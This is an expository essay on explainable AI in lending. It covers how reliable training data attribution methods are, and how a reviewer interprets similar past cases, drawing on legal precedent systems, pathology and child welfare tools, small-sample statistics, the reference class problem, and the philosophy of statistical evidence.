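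Sui, Wu and Sanner (2021), in *Representer Point Selection via Local Jacobian Expansion for Post-hoc Classifier Explanation*, found that a training case's weight, α, tends to outweigh its similarity to the test case, K. In one demonstration, the method returned the same three training images, in the same order, for four different test images that a network had put in the same class. A bank that used it might show the same three defaulters to every officer who reviewed a refusal. Those cases would illustrate what the model associates with default in general, which is closer to a global explanation than to a local one.

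The original method also has to retrain the last layer with a penalty on large parameters, and the user chooses how strong that penalty is. When Sui and colleagues varied the strength, the examples for the same image changed. It also became unclear whether the examples explained the original network or the modified one.

Their own version drops the penalty and adds the inverse Hessian, which keeps a few badly fitting cases from dominating. It returned different examples for different images in the same class, and these examples hardly changed when the researchers varied its settings. They also tested it on a German credit dataset after deliberately flipping 20 to 30 per cent of the labels. It found the corrupted cases slightly faster than influence functions did, and both did better than checking files at random. That is evidence that it helps to clean a dataset, but the experiment didn't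 measure whether its examples help anyone to judge a single loan.

### Accuracy and stability

All of this assumes that the scores are correct. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested this by comparing estimated influence with the result of retraining. For a badly classified handwritten digit, the correlation was 0.95 in a network with 2,600 parameters but only 0.24 in ResNet-50, a much deeper one. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, the correlation was below 0.15 for both images they tried.

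Accuracy also varied between decisions. In one small network, the correlation between the estimated and actual rankings ranged from 0.38 to 0.92, depending on the test image. A reviewer can't tell where her own case falls in such a range without doing the retraining that the estimate was meant to avoid.

One source of error is that the formula assumes a convex loss, shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Logistic regression has such a loss, and Basu and colleagues describe influence functions as generally accurate for linear models. A deep network's loss has many low points, and the one that training reaches depends on the random starting values of the parameters and the order of the training cases. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) describes the exact cause of the failures as unclear and examines whether the usual checks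 are sound.

The checks are questionable. When Basu and colleagues trained their ImageNet model a little longer on all the images, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679. A change that large can easily hide the effect of one photograph among 1.2 million.

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) studied this noise in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*. They took 150 training images of digits and 900 test images, which makes 135,000 pairs, and trained the network repeatedly with and without each training image. For each pair, they calculated a p-value to test whether the effect of deleting the training image could be distinguished from the differences between training runs. A p-value below 0.05 conventionally counts as a clear effect.

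When the starting values varied, the average p-value was 0.33 for digits and 0.69 for a similar experiment with photographs of objects. These figures come from real retraining, so a better estimation formula wouldn't have lowered them. When only the order of the training cases varied, the effect was clear on average for digits (0.025) but still not for photographs (0.49). With a larger type of network, the average p-value was higher even for digits (0.79).

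For most pairs of a training case and a decision, what these networks would have output without the case has no definite answer, because two models trained on identical data already differ by more than the case contributes. Nguyen and colleagues found a stable effect for a minority of pairs and recommend trusting attributions only for those, but identifying them requires repeated training. They also found that gradient-based scores track the effect of one additional training step on a case, not the effect of leaving it out from the start.

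The problem is much smaller for a bank that uses logistic regression than for one that uses a deep network, because logistic regression has a convex loss. Every full training run on the same data ends at practically the same parameters, so the question of which cases influenced a decision has one answer. In a large dataset, though, that answer will usually be that no single case mattered much, which makes it less useful as an explanation.

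### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has made attribution faster and more repeatable but has not settled which scores are right. *f-INE* (2025) again found that influence scores differed greatly when only the random seed or the order of the data changed. It proposes replacing the single score with a statistical test that compares the range of results from training runs that include a case with the range from runs that leave it out.

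*From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) reports the results closest to the bank's situation. It studied tabular foundation models, which are general-purpose models for tables of data like the bank's. It traced the models' behaviour back to the artificial tasks used in their training and measured how stable the resulting rankings were across seeds and snapshots. Stability was 0.85 for influence functions, 0.80 for TracIn and 0.78 for TRAK. Grouping the tasks by the mechanism that generated them raised these scores to 0.91, 0.84 and 0.84.

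Those numbers are respectable, but the paper warns that two methods can each give repeatable results and still identify different tasks as important, because they use different definitions of influence. An officer who saw a TracIn list and a TRAK list for the same decision might find different people on them and have equally good grounds for using either list.

Results for language models are mixed on whether these rankings are stable. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) looked for the training texts that shaped particular components of a model and found that the rankings stayed highly consistent across random seeds. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found that broad patterns were stable but individual rankings were not. Between different samples of 2,000 prompts, the overlap in the five highest-ranked features ranged from 0.25 to 0.67.

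A method can give consistent results and still often fail to find the right source. *DataDignity* (2026) trained a scoring model to find the source text behind a language model's answer. With straightforward queries, the search recovered 76 to 78 per cent of the sources within its first ten results. When the query referred to the material only indirectly, the share fell to 14 to 22 per cent. Retraining the scoring model with other random seeds changed these figures by less than one percentage point.

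The ranking of methods depends on the test. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that BM25, an ordinary keyword search, beats gradient-based methods on some benchmarks and loses to them on others. Some benchmarks test whether a method can find a text that states the same fact, and others test whether it can predict the effect of retraining.

Attribution is least settled for models that learn from their own attempts through reinforcement learning. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) tested whether gradients could identify the attempts that taught a model a certain behaviour. Three training runs with identical settings led to different conclusions. Repeating the test on one of the finished models with new outputs lowered the score from 0.62, which had counted as success, to 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

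### Developers and reviewers

These methods have succeeded mostly in work on whole models and datasets. Koh and Liang flipped the labels on a tenth of the emails in a collection and used influence to decide which emails a person should check first. This repaired the data faster than checking the emails with the highest loss first or checking in random order.

The outlier that influences many decisions is the ideal result for a developer. She can open file O, find that someone typed the income wrongly, correct it and retrain the model, and every later applicant benefits. The loan officer can't correct the training data and has to approve or refuse one application. Finding a faulty file that affects all applicants about equally doesn't help her choose.

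Interviews suggest that practitioners see a similar division. Nguyen, Kortukov and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations*, interviewed ten people who work with AI in fields such as healthcare and recruitment. Six developed models and four used them, and none had heard of data attribution. The developers spent much of their time on the quality of their data and wanted help finding wrong labels and unusual cases. One doubted that a single training case could be informative in a large dataset.

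The users mostly didn't know what data their systems had learned from. A doctor who used a prediction model said that similar cases would help in judging how far to trust it, but called looking into the training data a luxury there was no time for. The doctor wanted cases that resembled the patient, and a method that ranks training cases by influence doesn't necessarily find such cases.

A later report on the same interviews, *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues, 2024), concludes that the method suits developers better than users. This is weak evidence about reviewers, because the doctor was the only one of the four users who worked with predictions about individual people. Two of the others worked only with chatbots, and the third with chatbots and a tool for grouping data.

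The same report includes a survey of 31 developers, who each used a mock-up of a debugging tool to try to find the cause of a model's mistake. One of the two scenarios was a credit-scoring app. Participants could display one to ten training cases and rank them by the effect of deleting them, changing their labels or giving them more weight.

No participant chose to see only one case, and in 64 per cent of the answers they chose ten, the highest number on offer. They said that a group gave them a better overview and let them test their ideas about the cause. They were about evenly divided between the three kinds of change, depending on what they suspected. Standard influence functions, which estimate the effect of deleting one case, therefore did not match any participant's full set of preferences. The sample was small and came partly from the researchers' own contacts, but the preference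 for groups was so strong that chance is unlikely to explain it.

There is also a mathematical reason to look at groups. If the bank has two nearly identical files, deleting either one changes little because the other remains, while deleting both might change a lot. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that related cases can have a joint effect much larger than the sum of their separate effects. Ranking cases one at a time can miss such a group entirely. (Some methods instead search for the smallest set of cases whose removal would reverse a decision.)

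One experiment by Koh and Liang shows that influence can sometimes help with a single decision as well. They trained a model to predict whether diabetic patients would be readmitted to hospital within 30 days, using records of about 20,000 people. Only 24 were children under ten, of whom three had been readmitted. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the children who had not, so three of the four remaining children had been readmitted. The resulting model misclassified many children.

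They then picked one of those children and calculated the influence of every training case. The four remaining children were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential case. The model's parameters did not show this, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger weight than the one for being a child.

A doctor reviewing that child's prediction would have had a strong reason to distrust it, because almost everything the model had learned about children came from four patients. But the researchers had created the fault and knew what to look for. In an ordinary ranking, there is usually no such gap between the scores of the top four cases and the rest, so the doctor would need to see the scores further down the list as well as the four names.

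## What the reviewer must work out from the cases

Whether the bank selects past applicants by similarity or by influence, the loan officer gets a list of other people and has to work out what they imply for the current applicant. Fresz and colleagues object that similar past decisions "require too much interpretation" to explain a new one. Judging that objection requires knowing what the interpretation involves.

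Suppose that the ten people on the screen include A (€42,000, nine years in the job, repaid) and B (€52,000, two years, defaulted), whose file mentions debts of €60,000. The applicant has €40,000, two years in the job and no debts. The officer has six questions to answer:

1. *Why did the search select these people?* It may have given most weight to income or to length of service, and it may have ignored debts altogether.
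2. *Which shared features matter?* B and the applicant have each spent two years in their jobs, and perhaps both rent their homes. B's default is evidence against the applicant only if something they share tends to go with default.
3. *Which differences matter?* B earned more than the applicant and owed far more. Either difference might make B a poor guide.
4. *Was the earlier case rightly decided?* If the screen shows past refusals, the officer has to consider whether her colleagues were right to refuse. If it shows defaults, she has to consider whether the bank contributed to them, for example by charging B more interest than he could afford.
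5. *Are these people typical?* An officer who sees ten applicants can't tell whether the next forty would look the same. (How far ten cases can support a conclusion about one more person is a separate, statistical question.)
6. *How should she weigh cases that point both ways?* Seven people defaulted and three repaid. She could simply count them, or she could give most weight to the person who most resembles the applicant, who may be one of the three.

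The answers can change her verdict. If she decides that debt explains B's default and finds similar debts in the files of three other defaulters, she may set all four aside. That leaves three defaults and three repayments, although neither the model nor the list has changed. A colleague who opened no files would still see seven defaults in ten. But the reviewer should also open the files of the three who repaid. If they owed as much as B, debt probably doesn't explain the defaults, and she had no good reason to set anyone aside.

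A reviewer can't judge the recommendation for herself without doing this work. Some professions train their members to do it, and lawyers have the most explicit methods.

### Distinguishing a precedent

Cases that lawyers treat as alike often don't look alike. In *HYPO'S Legacy*, a history of research on AI and law, Bench-Capon mentions a line of decisions in which courts treated a scaffold, an elevator, a bottle of aerated water and a coffee urn as relevantly similar to a car. Each was dangerous without looking dangerous. A similarity measure based on physical descriptions would be unlikely to group them together.

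HYPO, which Edwina Rissland and her student Kevin Ashley developed in the 1980s, therefore compared cases by their legally relevant aspects. It covered American trade secrets law, which lets a company (the plaintiff) sue someone (the defendant) for misappropriating valuable information that the company had made reasonable efforts to keep secret. HYPO described 33 past cases along 13 dimensions. One dimension was how far the plaintiff had disclosed the information to outsiders, and more disclosure helped the defendant.

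The system built arguments in three steps:

1. One side cites a similar past case that its side won.
2. The other side *distinguishes* that case, which means pointing to differences that make it a poor guide. It can also cite counterexamples that are at least as similar.
3. The first side answers, for instance by distinguishing the counterexamples.

USM, the plaintiff in a dispute with Marson Fastener over blind rivets, could cite *Space Aero*, a case another plaintiff had won. Marson could reply that USM, unlike the plaintiff in *Space Aero*, had disclosed its secrets to outsiders, and could cite two equally relevant cases that defendants had won.

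HYPO ranked one case above another only if it shared with the rivet case every dimension the other did, and at least one more. *Space Aero* shared three dimensions with the rivet case, and one of the counterexamples shared only two. A simple count would have put *Space Aero* first, but the counterexample's two were not both among *Space Aero*'s three, so HYPO left the order open. A nearest-neighbour search has to put every case in order, and an officer who sees only the top ten can't tell that the order was debatable.

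Ashley and Vincent Aleven later built CATO to teach law students which differences they can use. It replaced the dimensions with 26 factors. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (2026) describes a factor as a stereotypical pattern of facts that favours one side, though other facts may defeat it. Some factors differ only slightly. For example, one applies if a person could have discovered the secret by reverse engineering (taking the product apart to see how it works), and another applies only if the defendant actually did so.

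Because each factor always favours the same side, a student can sort the differences between two cases by which side they favour. The officer could do the same if she treated B as a precedent for refusal. B's debts favoured refusal and the applicant has none, so she can distinguish B on that ground. B also had a higher income, which favoured approval, but B defaulted anyway, so this difference gives her no reason to expect better of an applicant who earns less. A distance formula treats both differences alike, since extra debt and extra income each move B farther from the applicant.

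CATO also covers replies to a distinction. To use A as a precedent for approval, the officer has to account for A having nine years in the job when the applicant has only two. If the applicant is a civil servant with a permanent contract, the officer can argue that the contract makes up for the short service, because both affect how secure her income is. CATO's term for this reply is *downplaying*. It works only when the two factors relate to the same underlying concern, and it is more persuasive when that relation is closer.

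### What a list of factors leaves open

Bench-Capon (2021), in *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions*, considers how well such arguments could explain the prediction of a machine-learning system. One of his examples has two precedents and a new case, *Bribed*:

| Case | Winner | In the plaintiff's favour | In the defendant's favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Deceived* | Plaintiff | Security measures; the defendant used deception | Disclosure to outsiders; information available elsewhere |
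| *NoMeasures* | Defendant | The defendant bribed an employee | Disclosure to outsiders; information available elsewhere |
| *Bribed* | Undecided | Security measures; the defendant bribed an employee | Disclosure to outsiders; reverse engineering possible |

The plaintiff in *Bribed* cites *Deceived*, because both companies took security measures and had disclosed information to outsiders. The defendant answers that there was no deception this time, that reverse engineering was possible, and that *NoMeasures* is just as similar and was decided for the defendant. The plaintiff replies that bribery is as improper as deception, that the plaintiff in *Deceived* won although the information was available elsewhere, and that the company in *NoMeasures* had taken no security measures.

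Those replies are sensible, but the method also generates implausible ones that fit its definitions. One is that the lack of deception in *Bribed* doesn't matter because the information in *Deceived* was available elsewhere. The explanation lists every reply without showing which succeeded. Bench-Capon writes, "The reason for the decision is there, but the user must extract it." *Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning* (2022) also notes that users of CATO must decide for themselves which side the factors favour on balance. The officer would therefore still have to weigh the cases even if the bank labelled every feature with the side it favours.

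Grouping the factors by legal issue makes this easier. The court has to decide whether the information was a trade secret and whether the defendant misappropriated it. Nobody in *Bribed* disputes that the defendant used improper means, so the reviewer can ignore the exchange about bribery and deception. A bank could likewise consider whether an applicant can afford the repayments separately from whether she has paid earlier debts on time.

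Courts also give reasons for their decisions, which can settle what a precedent stands for. *Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery* concerned the recipe for a drink called Lynchburg Lemonade. Mason had taken security measures and his product was unique, and he won although the defendants argued that others could easily duplicate the recipe. The court didn't mention uniqueness when it discussed the ease of copying, so Bench-Capon concludes that the security measures were enough by themselves to outweigh it. On that reading, a later plaintiff whose product isn't unique could still rely on the case.

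The officer can't interpret B's default this way. An earlier refusal may come with a memo giving a colleague's reasons, but usually nobody recorded why a borrower defaulted. Past outcomes can therefore be harder to interpret than past decisions.

Labelling cases with factors is also laborious. CATO contained 148 cases, and human analysts assigned the factors to each. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025) reports that the older systems required extensive manual work of this kind. Language models might do some of it for a bank with 50,000 files, though the same paper warns that their reasoning is difficult to evaluate.

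### Similar-case searches in Chinese courts

For decades, China's Supreme People's Court told judges not to cite earlier decisions. Guidance from July 2020 now requires them to search for similar cases in several situations, such as when a court president supervises the case or when no legal rule clearly applies. According to Xu, in *Rethinking China's Emerging Case Law System*, a case is similar under the guidance if it resembles the present one in its basic facts, main points of dispute, application of law or other aspects. The judge must therefore decide which kind of resemblance matters.

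The guidance is more precise about the order of the search, which depends on the authority of the source:

1. Guiding Cases, which the Supreme People's Court selects and edits (229 by May 2024).
2. The same court's other judgments and the typical cases it publishes.
3. Judgments of the province's high court and the reference cases it publishes.
4. Judgments of any court above the judge's own, and of the judge's own court.

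A judge who finds a similar case at one level does not have to search the next. Judges must "consult and follow" a similar Guiding Case, but the other cases are optional references. The decisions about the ten people on the loan officer's screen are not ranked this way, so a refusal by a senior credit committee looks the same to her as a refusal by a trainee.

Xu analysed 2,883 cases up to the end of 2021 in which the published judgment mentioned a similar-case search, counting linked cases once. In 85 per cent, the court did not respond to the similar cases a litigant had submitted or to a request for a search. Courts applied similar cases in 171 cases and considered but did not apply them in 247.

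The Supreme People's Court requires courts to respond whenever a litigant cites a Guiding Case, but they did not respond in 524 of the 806 cases Xu examined. Courts that did respond could decline to follow the Guiding Case with a single sentence saying that the facts were different. The facts of any two cases differ somewhere, so such a sentence doesn't show that the judge compared them. The loan officer could likewise write it about all ten past applicants without reading their files.

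A judge who doesn't mention the cases in a judgment hasn't necessarily ignored them, as one of the courts in Xu's study pointed out. Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2019), in *Precedent and Chinese Judges*, recorded what judges read as well as what they wrote. They gave 48 Chinese judges up to an hour to decide a fictitious appeal adapted from a case at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Each judge received one of three precedents at random. Of those whose precedent strongly favoured the defendant, 60 per cent reversed the conviction, compared with 14 and 18 per cent in the other two groups.

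The judges spent 13 per cent of their time on the precedent and 4 per cent on the statutes, yet only 29 per cent of them mentioned the precedent in their reasons. They had a motive to leave it out because the Supreme People's Court still forbade them to cite ordinary precedents. A loan officer may have no such motive, but the experiment shows that past cases can change a decision without appearing in the written reasons. A bank therefore can't assume that an officer's notes will show how she used the ten past cases on her screen.

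### Pathologists and image search

Pathologists, who diagnose disease from samples of tissue and fluid, often look for similar images when they are unsure about a sample. Cai, Reif and colleagues built them a search tool called SMILY, described in *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (2019). SMILY retrieves the images from past patients that are closest to the new one in a neural network's internal representation.

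Pathologists who tried early versions wanted to control which kind of similarity counted. A sample can contain glands, inflammation and marks left by the preparation of the slide, and the relevant feature may change as the diagnosis proceeds. The pathologists also wanted to see images that looked similar but had a different diagnosis, to avoid missing an alternative.

The team added three main controls, which let a pathologist crop the image to the region of interest, mark useful results to get more like them, or move a slider for a medical concept such as fused glands. To make the sliders, two pathologists marked which concepts were visible in each of 100 images. For each concept, the team then used a simple classifier to find the direction in the network's representation that led towards images containing it. Moving the slider shifts the starting point of the search in that direction.

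Twelve pathologists tested SMILY on six prostate images that earlier experts had disagreed about. Each used SMILY for three of the images and an ordinary ranked list for the other three. All twelve preferred SMILY. On seven-point scales, they rated the usefulness of the retrieved images at 4.7 with SMILY and 3.7 with the list, and their own effort at 2.8 and 3.3 respectively.

The interviews show that the first of the officer's questions can take even experts a lot of work to answer. Pathologists who couldn't see why an image had appeared made up theories, for example that the search had matched single nuclei. One called an irrelevant lookalike a "red herring". Others wondered whether the tool was wrong or had found something they had missed. They could use the controls to test these ideas, for example by cropping out a gland and searching again. A loan officer could run a similar test if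 the bank let her remove income from the search and check whether B still appeared.

Cai and colleagues warn that the controls can also lead to confirmation bias, because a pathologist can keep adjusting the search until the results support the diagnosis she already favours. They found no sign of worse decisions. Participants rated SMILY's capability at 6.0, against 4.7 for the ordinary list, but their diagnoses were not significantly more or less accurate with it. Twelve people were too few to reveal a small difference. The study therefore supports the claim that experts want these controls, but it does not show whether the extra trust was justified.

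### Child welfare screeners and laypeople

Child welfare screeners in a Colorado county reacted less favourably to similar cases. They work in teams that spend five to ten minutes deciding whether to investigate each report of possible abuse. A model gives them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on how likely the child is to be removed from home within two years. *Sibyl* (2021) describes how researchers worked with 19 screeners to design displays to accompany the score. One display showed timelines of similar past cases, found by a nearest-neighbour search that weighted all features equally.

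Before seeing the display of similar cases, some screeners wanted one, while others expected it to contain too much information for the time they had. When they saw it, they worried that it would lead to poor decisions. Their practice discourages deciding a case by others that seem similar, because this can cause bias and self-fulfilling prophecies. The researchers left the display out of the decision tool, though county officials thought it could help them investigate unusual predictions afterwards.

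The kind of outcome recorded in the past cases may explain part of the difference between the screeners and the pathologists. A past patient's tumour was there whatever the doctors decided, whereas a child's removal from home is itself an official decision and may depend on whether screeners chose to investigate. If screeners had investigated certain families too readily, the resulting removals could be mistaken for evidence that similar families need investigating.

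Laypeople find similar cases easy to understand, but they may still not understand the model. Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *EUCA*, interviewed 32 laypeople about imaginary decisions made with the help of AI, such as pricing a house or assessing their own risk of diabetes. Participants saw different kinds of explanation on separate cards and understood the similar examples intuitively. One 33-year-old doubted a prediction of diabetes until reading about someone similar who had developed it, which made the prediction emotionally convincing.

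The similar examples showed little about how the AI had reached its result. Participants made up a process by comparing the examples. The researchers had filled the cards by hand, mostly with placeholder content, so no real model was behind the process participants imagined.

Participants were easily confused when similar examples had different predictions. One complained that there were too many choices. This is a problem for the bank, because its list is informative only if it includes the three people who repaid, and those cases may also be the hardest for a reader to use. Participants asked for tables that put the cases side by side and highlighted the important features.

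### Whether other explanations need less interpretation

Defenders of similar cases can reply that every explanation needs interpretation, and the same interviews support them. Some participants treated feature attributions as causes. One decided to focus on diet instead of daily exercise because body weight contributed more to the predicted risk of diabetes. Others mistook decision rules for instructions that people had written for the AI. Fresz and colleagues themselves accept that other explanations can be ambiguous and then need a documented interpretation.

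The reply is correct, but similar cases add a step. The officer learns from a feature attribution that the applicant's two years in the job counted most towards refusal, and she has to judge whether that is a good reason. If she has the ten cases instead, she must guess the reason before she can judge it, though she may also learn of B's debts from his file.

Another reply is that experts may read cases more easily than numerical weights. This fits the pathologists, and also the Chinese judges, 68 per cent of whom opened the precedent before the statute. But the screeners were experts too, and they were most interested in the display that showed how much each feature had contributed to the score. Expertise in the subject therefore doesn't seem to be enough. It probably matters more whether a profession already works by comparing cases and regards that as good practice.

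The amount of work also depends on the records. An officer can compare two labelled figures for ten people in a minute or two, but with 40 figures for each person she has 400 to read. The work increases if the search used a network's unlabelled internal numbers, the cases had different outcomes, or the deadline is short. Written reasons and a clear indication of which outcome each feature supports reduce it.

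A past case needs the least interpretation when the borrower was stronger than the applicant in every relevant respect and still defaulted. Every relevant difference then counts against the applicant, so the officer can't use one to set the case aside and doesn't have to weigh them against each other. She still has to know which respects are relevant, and a single default may have been bad luck.

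## From a group of similar cases to one person

Suppose the ten people on the loan officer's screen are the most similar past applicants in the bank's files, and the files are accurate. Seven of the ten defaulted. The officer still has to decide what this shows about the new applicant, and ten is a small number to judge from.

### Ten cases as a sample

Treat the ten as a random sample from a large population of applicants like the present one. That population has some true default rate, and a sample of ten can easily contain seven defaulters when the true rate is well above or below 70 per cent. A confidence interval gives the range of rates that fit the sample reasonably well. For *k* defaults among *n* people, the 95 per cent Wilson interval, which suits small samples, contains every rate *p* for which

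|k/n − p| ≤ 1.96 × √( p(1 − p)/n )

The right-hand side is roughly the largest gap to expect between the true rate and the sample's rate in 95 samples out of 100. The interval runs from about 40 to 89 per cent for 7 of 10, and from 67 to 73 per cent for 700 of 1,000.

Dodge quotes a participant in the reoffending experiment who thought it unfair to compare a defendant with only 22 identical people, little more than half of whom had reoffended. If 12 of the 22 had reoffended, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the reoffending rate runs from 35 to 73 per cent, so 22 cases are too few to tell whether most such people reoffend.

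A wide interval can still be good enough for a decision. If the bank earns €1,500 on a loan that is repaid and loses €6,000 on a default, it loses money on average once the risk of default exceeds 20 per cent. The whole interval from 40 to 89 per cent lies above that. Seven defaults out of ten are also quite strong evidence that the risk is higher than average, although they are poor evidence of the exact risk. In the LendingClub records described earlier, about 16 per cent of issued loans ended in default. At that rate, only about one in 5,000 random samples of ten borrowers would include seven or more defaulters.

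However, nearest neighbours are chosen for closeness, not at random, and the tenth may come from a group with a different default rate from the first. Their outcomes may also be connected. If five of the seven defaulters lost their jobs when the same employer closed, their defaults are closer to one independent event than to five. Extending the list to the hundred nearest applicants, with 70 defaults, would narrow the interval to between 60 and 78 per cent, but many of the added people would resemble the applicant less. The interval for the ten therefore probably understates the uncertainty about her.

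### Which group she belongs to

The ten borrowers may also be a mixture of people with different risks. Suppose that six had temporary contracts and all six defaulted, while only one of the four with permanent contracts did. The bank's system didn't record the type of contract, but the officer finds it in the files, and the applicant's contract is permanent. The default rate among borrowers with permanent contracts is 25 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for all ten. But the lower rate is based on only four borrowers, and its interval runs from about 5 to 70 per cent, so the applicant's risk could be far below the bank's limit of 20 per cent or far above it.

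She also has to ask whether the pattern is due to chance. If contracts had nothing to do with default, the chance that six particular people would all be among the seven defaulters is 1 in 30. That is fairly persuasive evidence of a link if she had planned to check contracts from the start. But if she looked through thirty irrelevant details, each dividing the list six to four, she should expect about one pattern this neat by luck.

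She could also use details other than the type of contract. Suppose that the applicant works in retail and that five of the ten did too: four of the people with temporary contracts and the one permanent employee who defaulted.

| Group | Defaulted | Rate | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 7 of 10 | 70% | 40–89% |
| Permanent contract | 1 of 4 | 25% | 5–70% |
| Retail | 5 of 5 | 100% | 57–100% |
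| Permanent contract and retail | 1 of 1 | 100% | 21–100% |

The applicant belongs to all four groups, and their different rates don't show which group to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023), which concerns predictions in medicine, argues that treating a probability as a degree of belief doesn't get rid of the problem, and cites 2007 work by the philosopher Alan Hájek in support. An officer who says 70 per cent is merely how confident she feels must still explain why she based it on all ten people and not on four of them.

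Choosing the narrowest group available can rest the whole judgment on one person, as in the last row of the table. *The specific evidence rule* objects to this in principle, because a group so precise that it has a single member is no longer general, and only a general group can support an inference from some people to others. If the applicant were the only member of her group, the group would have no record until she had repaid or defaulted.

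*A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem* proposes choosing the group by model selection, a branch of statistics that tests whether additional detail improves the fit enough to justify a more complex model. One common rule, the small-sample version of Akaike's information criterion, favours a close fit to the data, penalises every additional rate that has to be estimated, and selects the option with the lowest score. For the ten applicants, a single rate scores 14.7, separate rates by contract 10.2, separate rates by retail 12.4, and separate rates for every combination of the two 16.0. Under this rule, the officer would judge the applicant by the four permanent employees. The rule gives her a principled way to choose, but it doesn't narrow the interval for those four or account for how many other details she tried first.

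The bank can do better with all its files instead of ten. It could record contracts from now on and test whether they improve its predictions for thousands of borrowers. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that making many predictions at once mitigates the problem, and that statistical tools can minimise it across the whole set but can't solve it for one individual. That may be all a lender needs to make a profit, but the officer still doesn't know which rate is right for the person in front of her.

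### Judging one person by what others did

Even an exact rate from an undisputed group might not justify a judgment about one of its members. Courts and philosophers have argued about this for decades, usually using invented traffic accidents as examples. In *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (Thomson, 1986), a cab forces a Mrs Smith off the road at night. She couldn't see its colour, but Red Cab operated six of the ten cabs in town. A civil claim only has to be more probable than not, and the probability that a Red Cab driver was responsible is 0.6. Yet most people are uneasy about making Red Cab pay.

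Thomson suspects that they want individualised evidence, meaning evidence with a suitable causal connection to the fact in dispute. A witness's report that the cab looked red counts, because the cab's colour would explain what the witness saw. News that a party for Red Cab's drivers had turned into a drunken brawl that evening would also count, because the party would explain the accident. If a red cab hit a parked car four blocks farther on and its driver seemed drunk, his drunkenness would explain both crashes. Red Cab's share of the town's cabs is not individualised evidence, because it explains none of these things.

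In the loan case, the first kind of evidence can't exist, because a future default hasn't left any traces, but the other two kinds can. A letter from the applicant's employer ending her job would help to explain a later default. Her own missed payments might share a cause with a later default, such as a chronic shortage of money. The seven past defaults usually have no such connection with her, unless she works for the same failing employer as the people who defaulted. Thomson allows for this, since she accepts that statistics can be individualised evidence. Figures showing that a firm employs few people of one race may point to an intention to discriminate, which would also explain why it rejected a particular job applicant.

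Thomson uses a lottery to explain why the connection matters. Bert holds five of a hundred tickets, so Alfred can be 95 per cent sure that Bert will lose. But Alfred doesn't *know* it, and it would be wrong for him to tell Bert that he knew and let him throw the tickets away. Someone who learned that the seller had torn up a ticket's stub before the draw would have a guarantee that the ticket would lose, which Alfred lacks. Thomson holds that a speaker needs to be surer of having a guarantee when more depends on the claim. She compares a jury's verdict, which imposes liability, with a claim to know.

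A bank that refuses a loan claims only that the risk of default is too high, which can be true even if the applicant would have repaid. Group statistics can support that claim, but they wouldn't justify an officer telling the applicant that she won't repay.

Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, explain the unease through a property they call sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would probably not have held it had it been false. They compare two pieces of evidence that a bus belongs to the Blue Bus Company. One is an identification by a witness who is 70 per cent reliable, and the other is the fact that the company owns 70 per cent of the buses. If the bus had belonged to someone else, the witness would probably have said so, but the company's share would have been the same. Likewise, the officer would see the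 same seven defaults even if the applicant were going to repay.

Enoch and colleagues ask readers to choose a criminal justice system for their children. One system convicts only on sensitive evidence, while the other convicts fewer innocent people. Enoch and colleagues would choose the second, so they don't conclude that courts should prefer sensitive evidence for its own sake. They also reject a suggestion by Mark Colyvan, Helen Regan and Scott Ferson, who asked in the title of a 2001 paper whether it is a crime to belong to a reference class. Enoch and colleagues answer that a court that relies on statistics punishes people for the crime, and that individuals are entitled to accurate procedures.

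Their own reason for caution concerns incentives. Suppose a thousand people attend a stadium event and only ten bought tickets. If a court convicts any spectator on that figure alone, buying a ticket gives no protection, so the threat of conviction gives nobody a reason to buy one. Similarly, a bank that judges a loan applicant by what seven strangers did gives her no reason to pay on time, whereas a bank that looks at her own payment record does. This is a good argument about how to design lending rules, but it doesn't make the seven defaults any less informative about her risk.

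### All evidence rests on generalisations

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer denies that evidence about an individual is a separate kind of evidence, to be preferred to evidence about groups. *A Ride on the Blue Bus* (2001) describes a blind passenger who testifies that the vehicle he heard was a bus. His testimony is only as good as the generalisation that such sounds usually come from buses, and the same is true of testimony based on sight. The applicant's missed payments count against her only because people who have missed payments tend to miss more. In an everyday example from Liu and Liang's *What It Means to Respect Individuality* (2020), hearing one person call another "sweetie" suggests that they are a couple, but only because people who aren't couples seldom use the word.

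Direct evidence can also be less accurate than a statistic. *A Ride on the Blue Bus* borrows an example from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which 85 per cent of a town's taxis are green and 15 per cent are blue. A witness who is right 80 per cent of the time says that the taxi in an accident was blue. Of every 100 taxis, the witness would correctly call 12 of the 15 blue ones blue and mistakenly call 17 of the 85 green ones blue. So 17 of the 29 taxis that the witness calls blue are green, and the taxi was probably green (59 per cent) despite the testimony. An officer who met the applicant, found her trustworthy and ignored the seven defaults could make the same mistake.

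Schauer's reply shows that even evidence about one person relies on statistics. It leaves Thomson's distinction partly intact, because a missed payment is still something the applicant did, and it may share a cause with what she does next. Schauer also points out that a court awards Mrs Smith all her damages or none, although a statistician might have Red Cab pay 60 per cent of them. This makes the court's problem harder than the bank's, because a bank can often adjust its decision to the risk by lending less or charging more interest.

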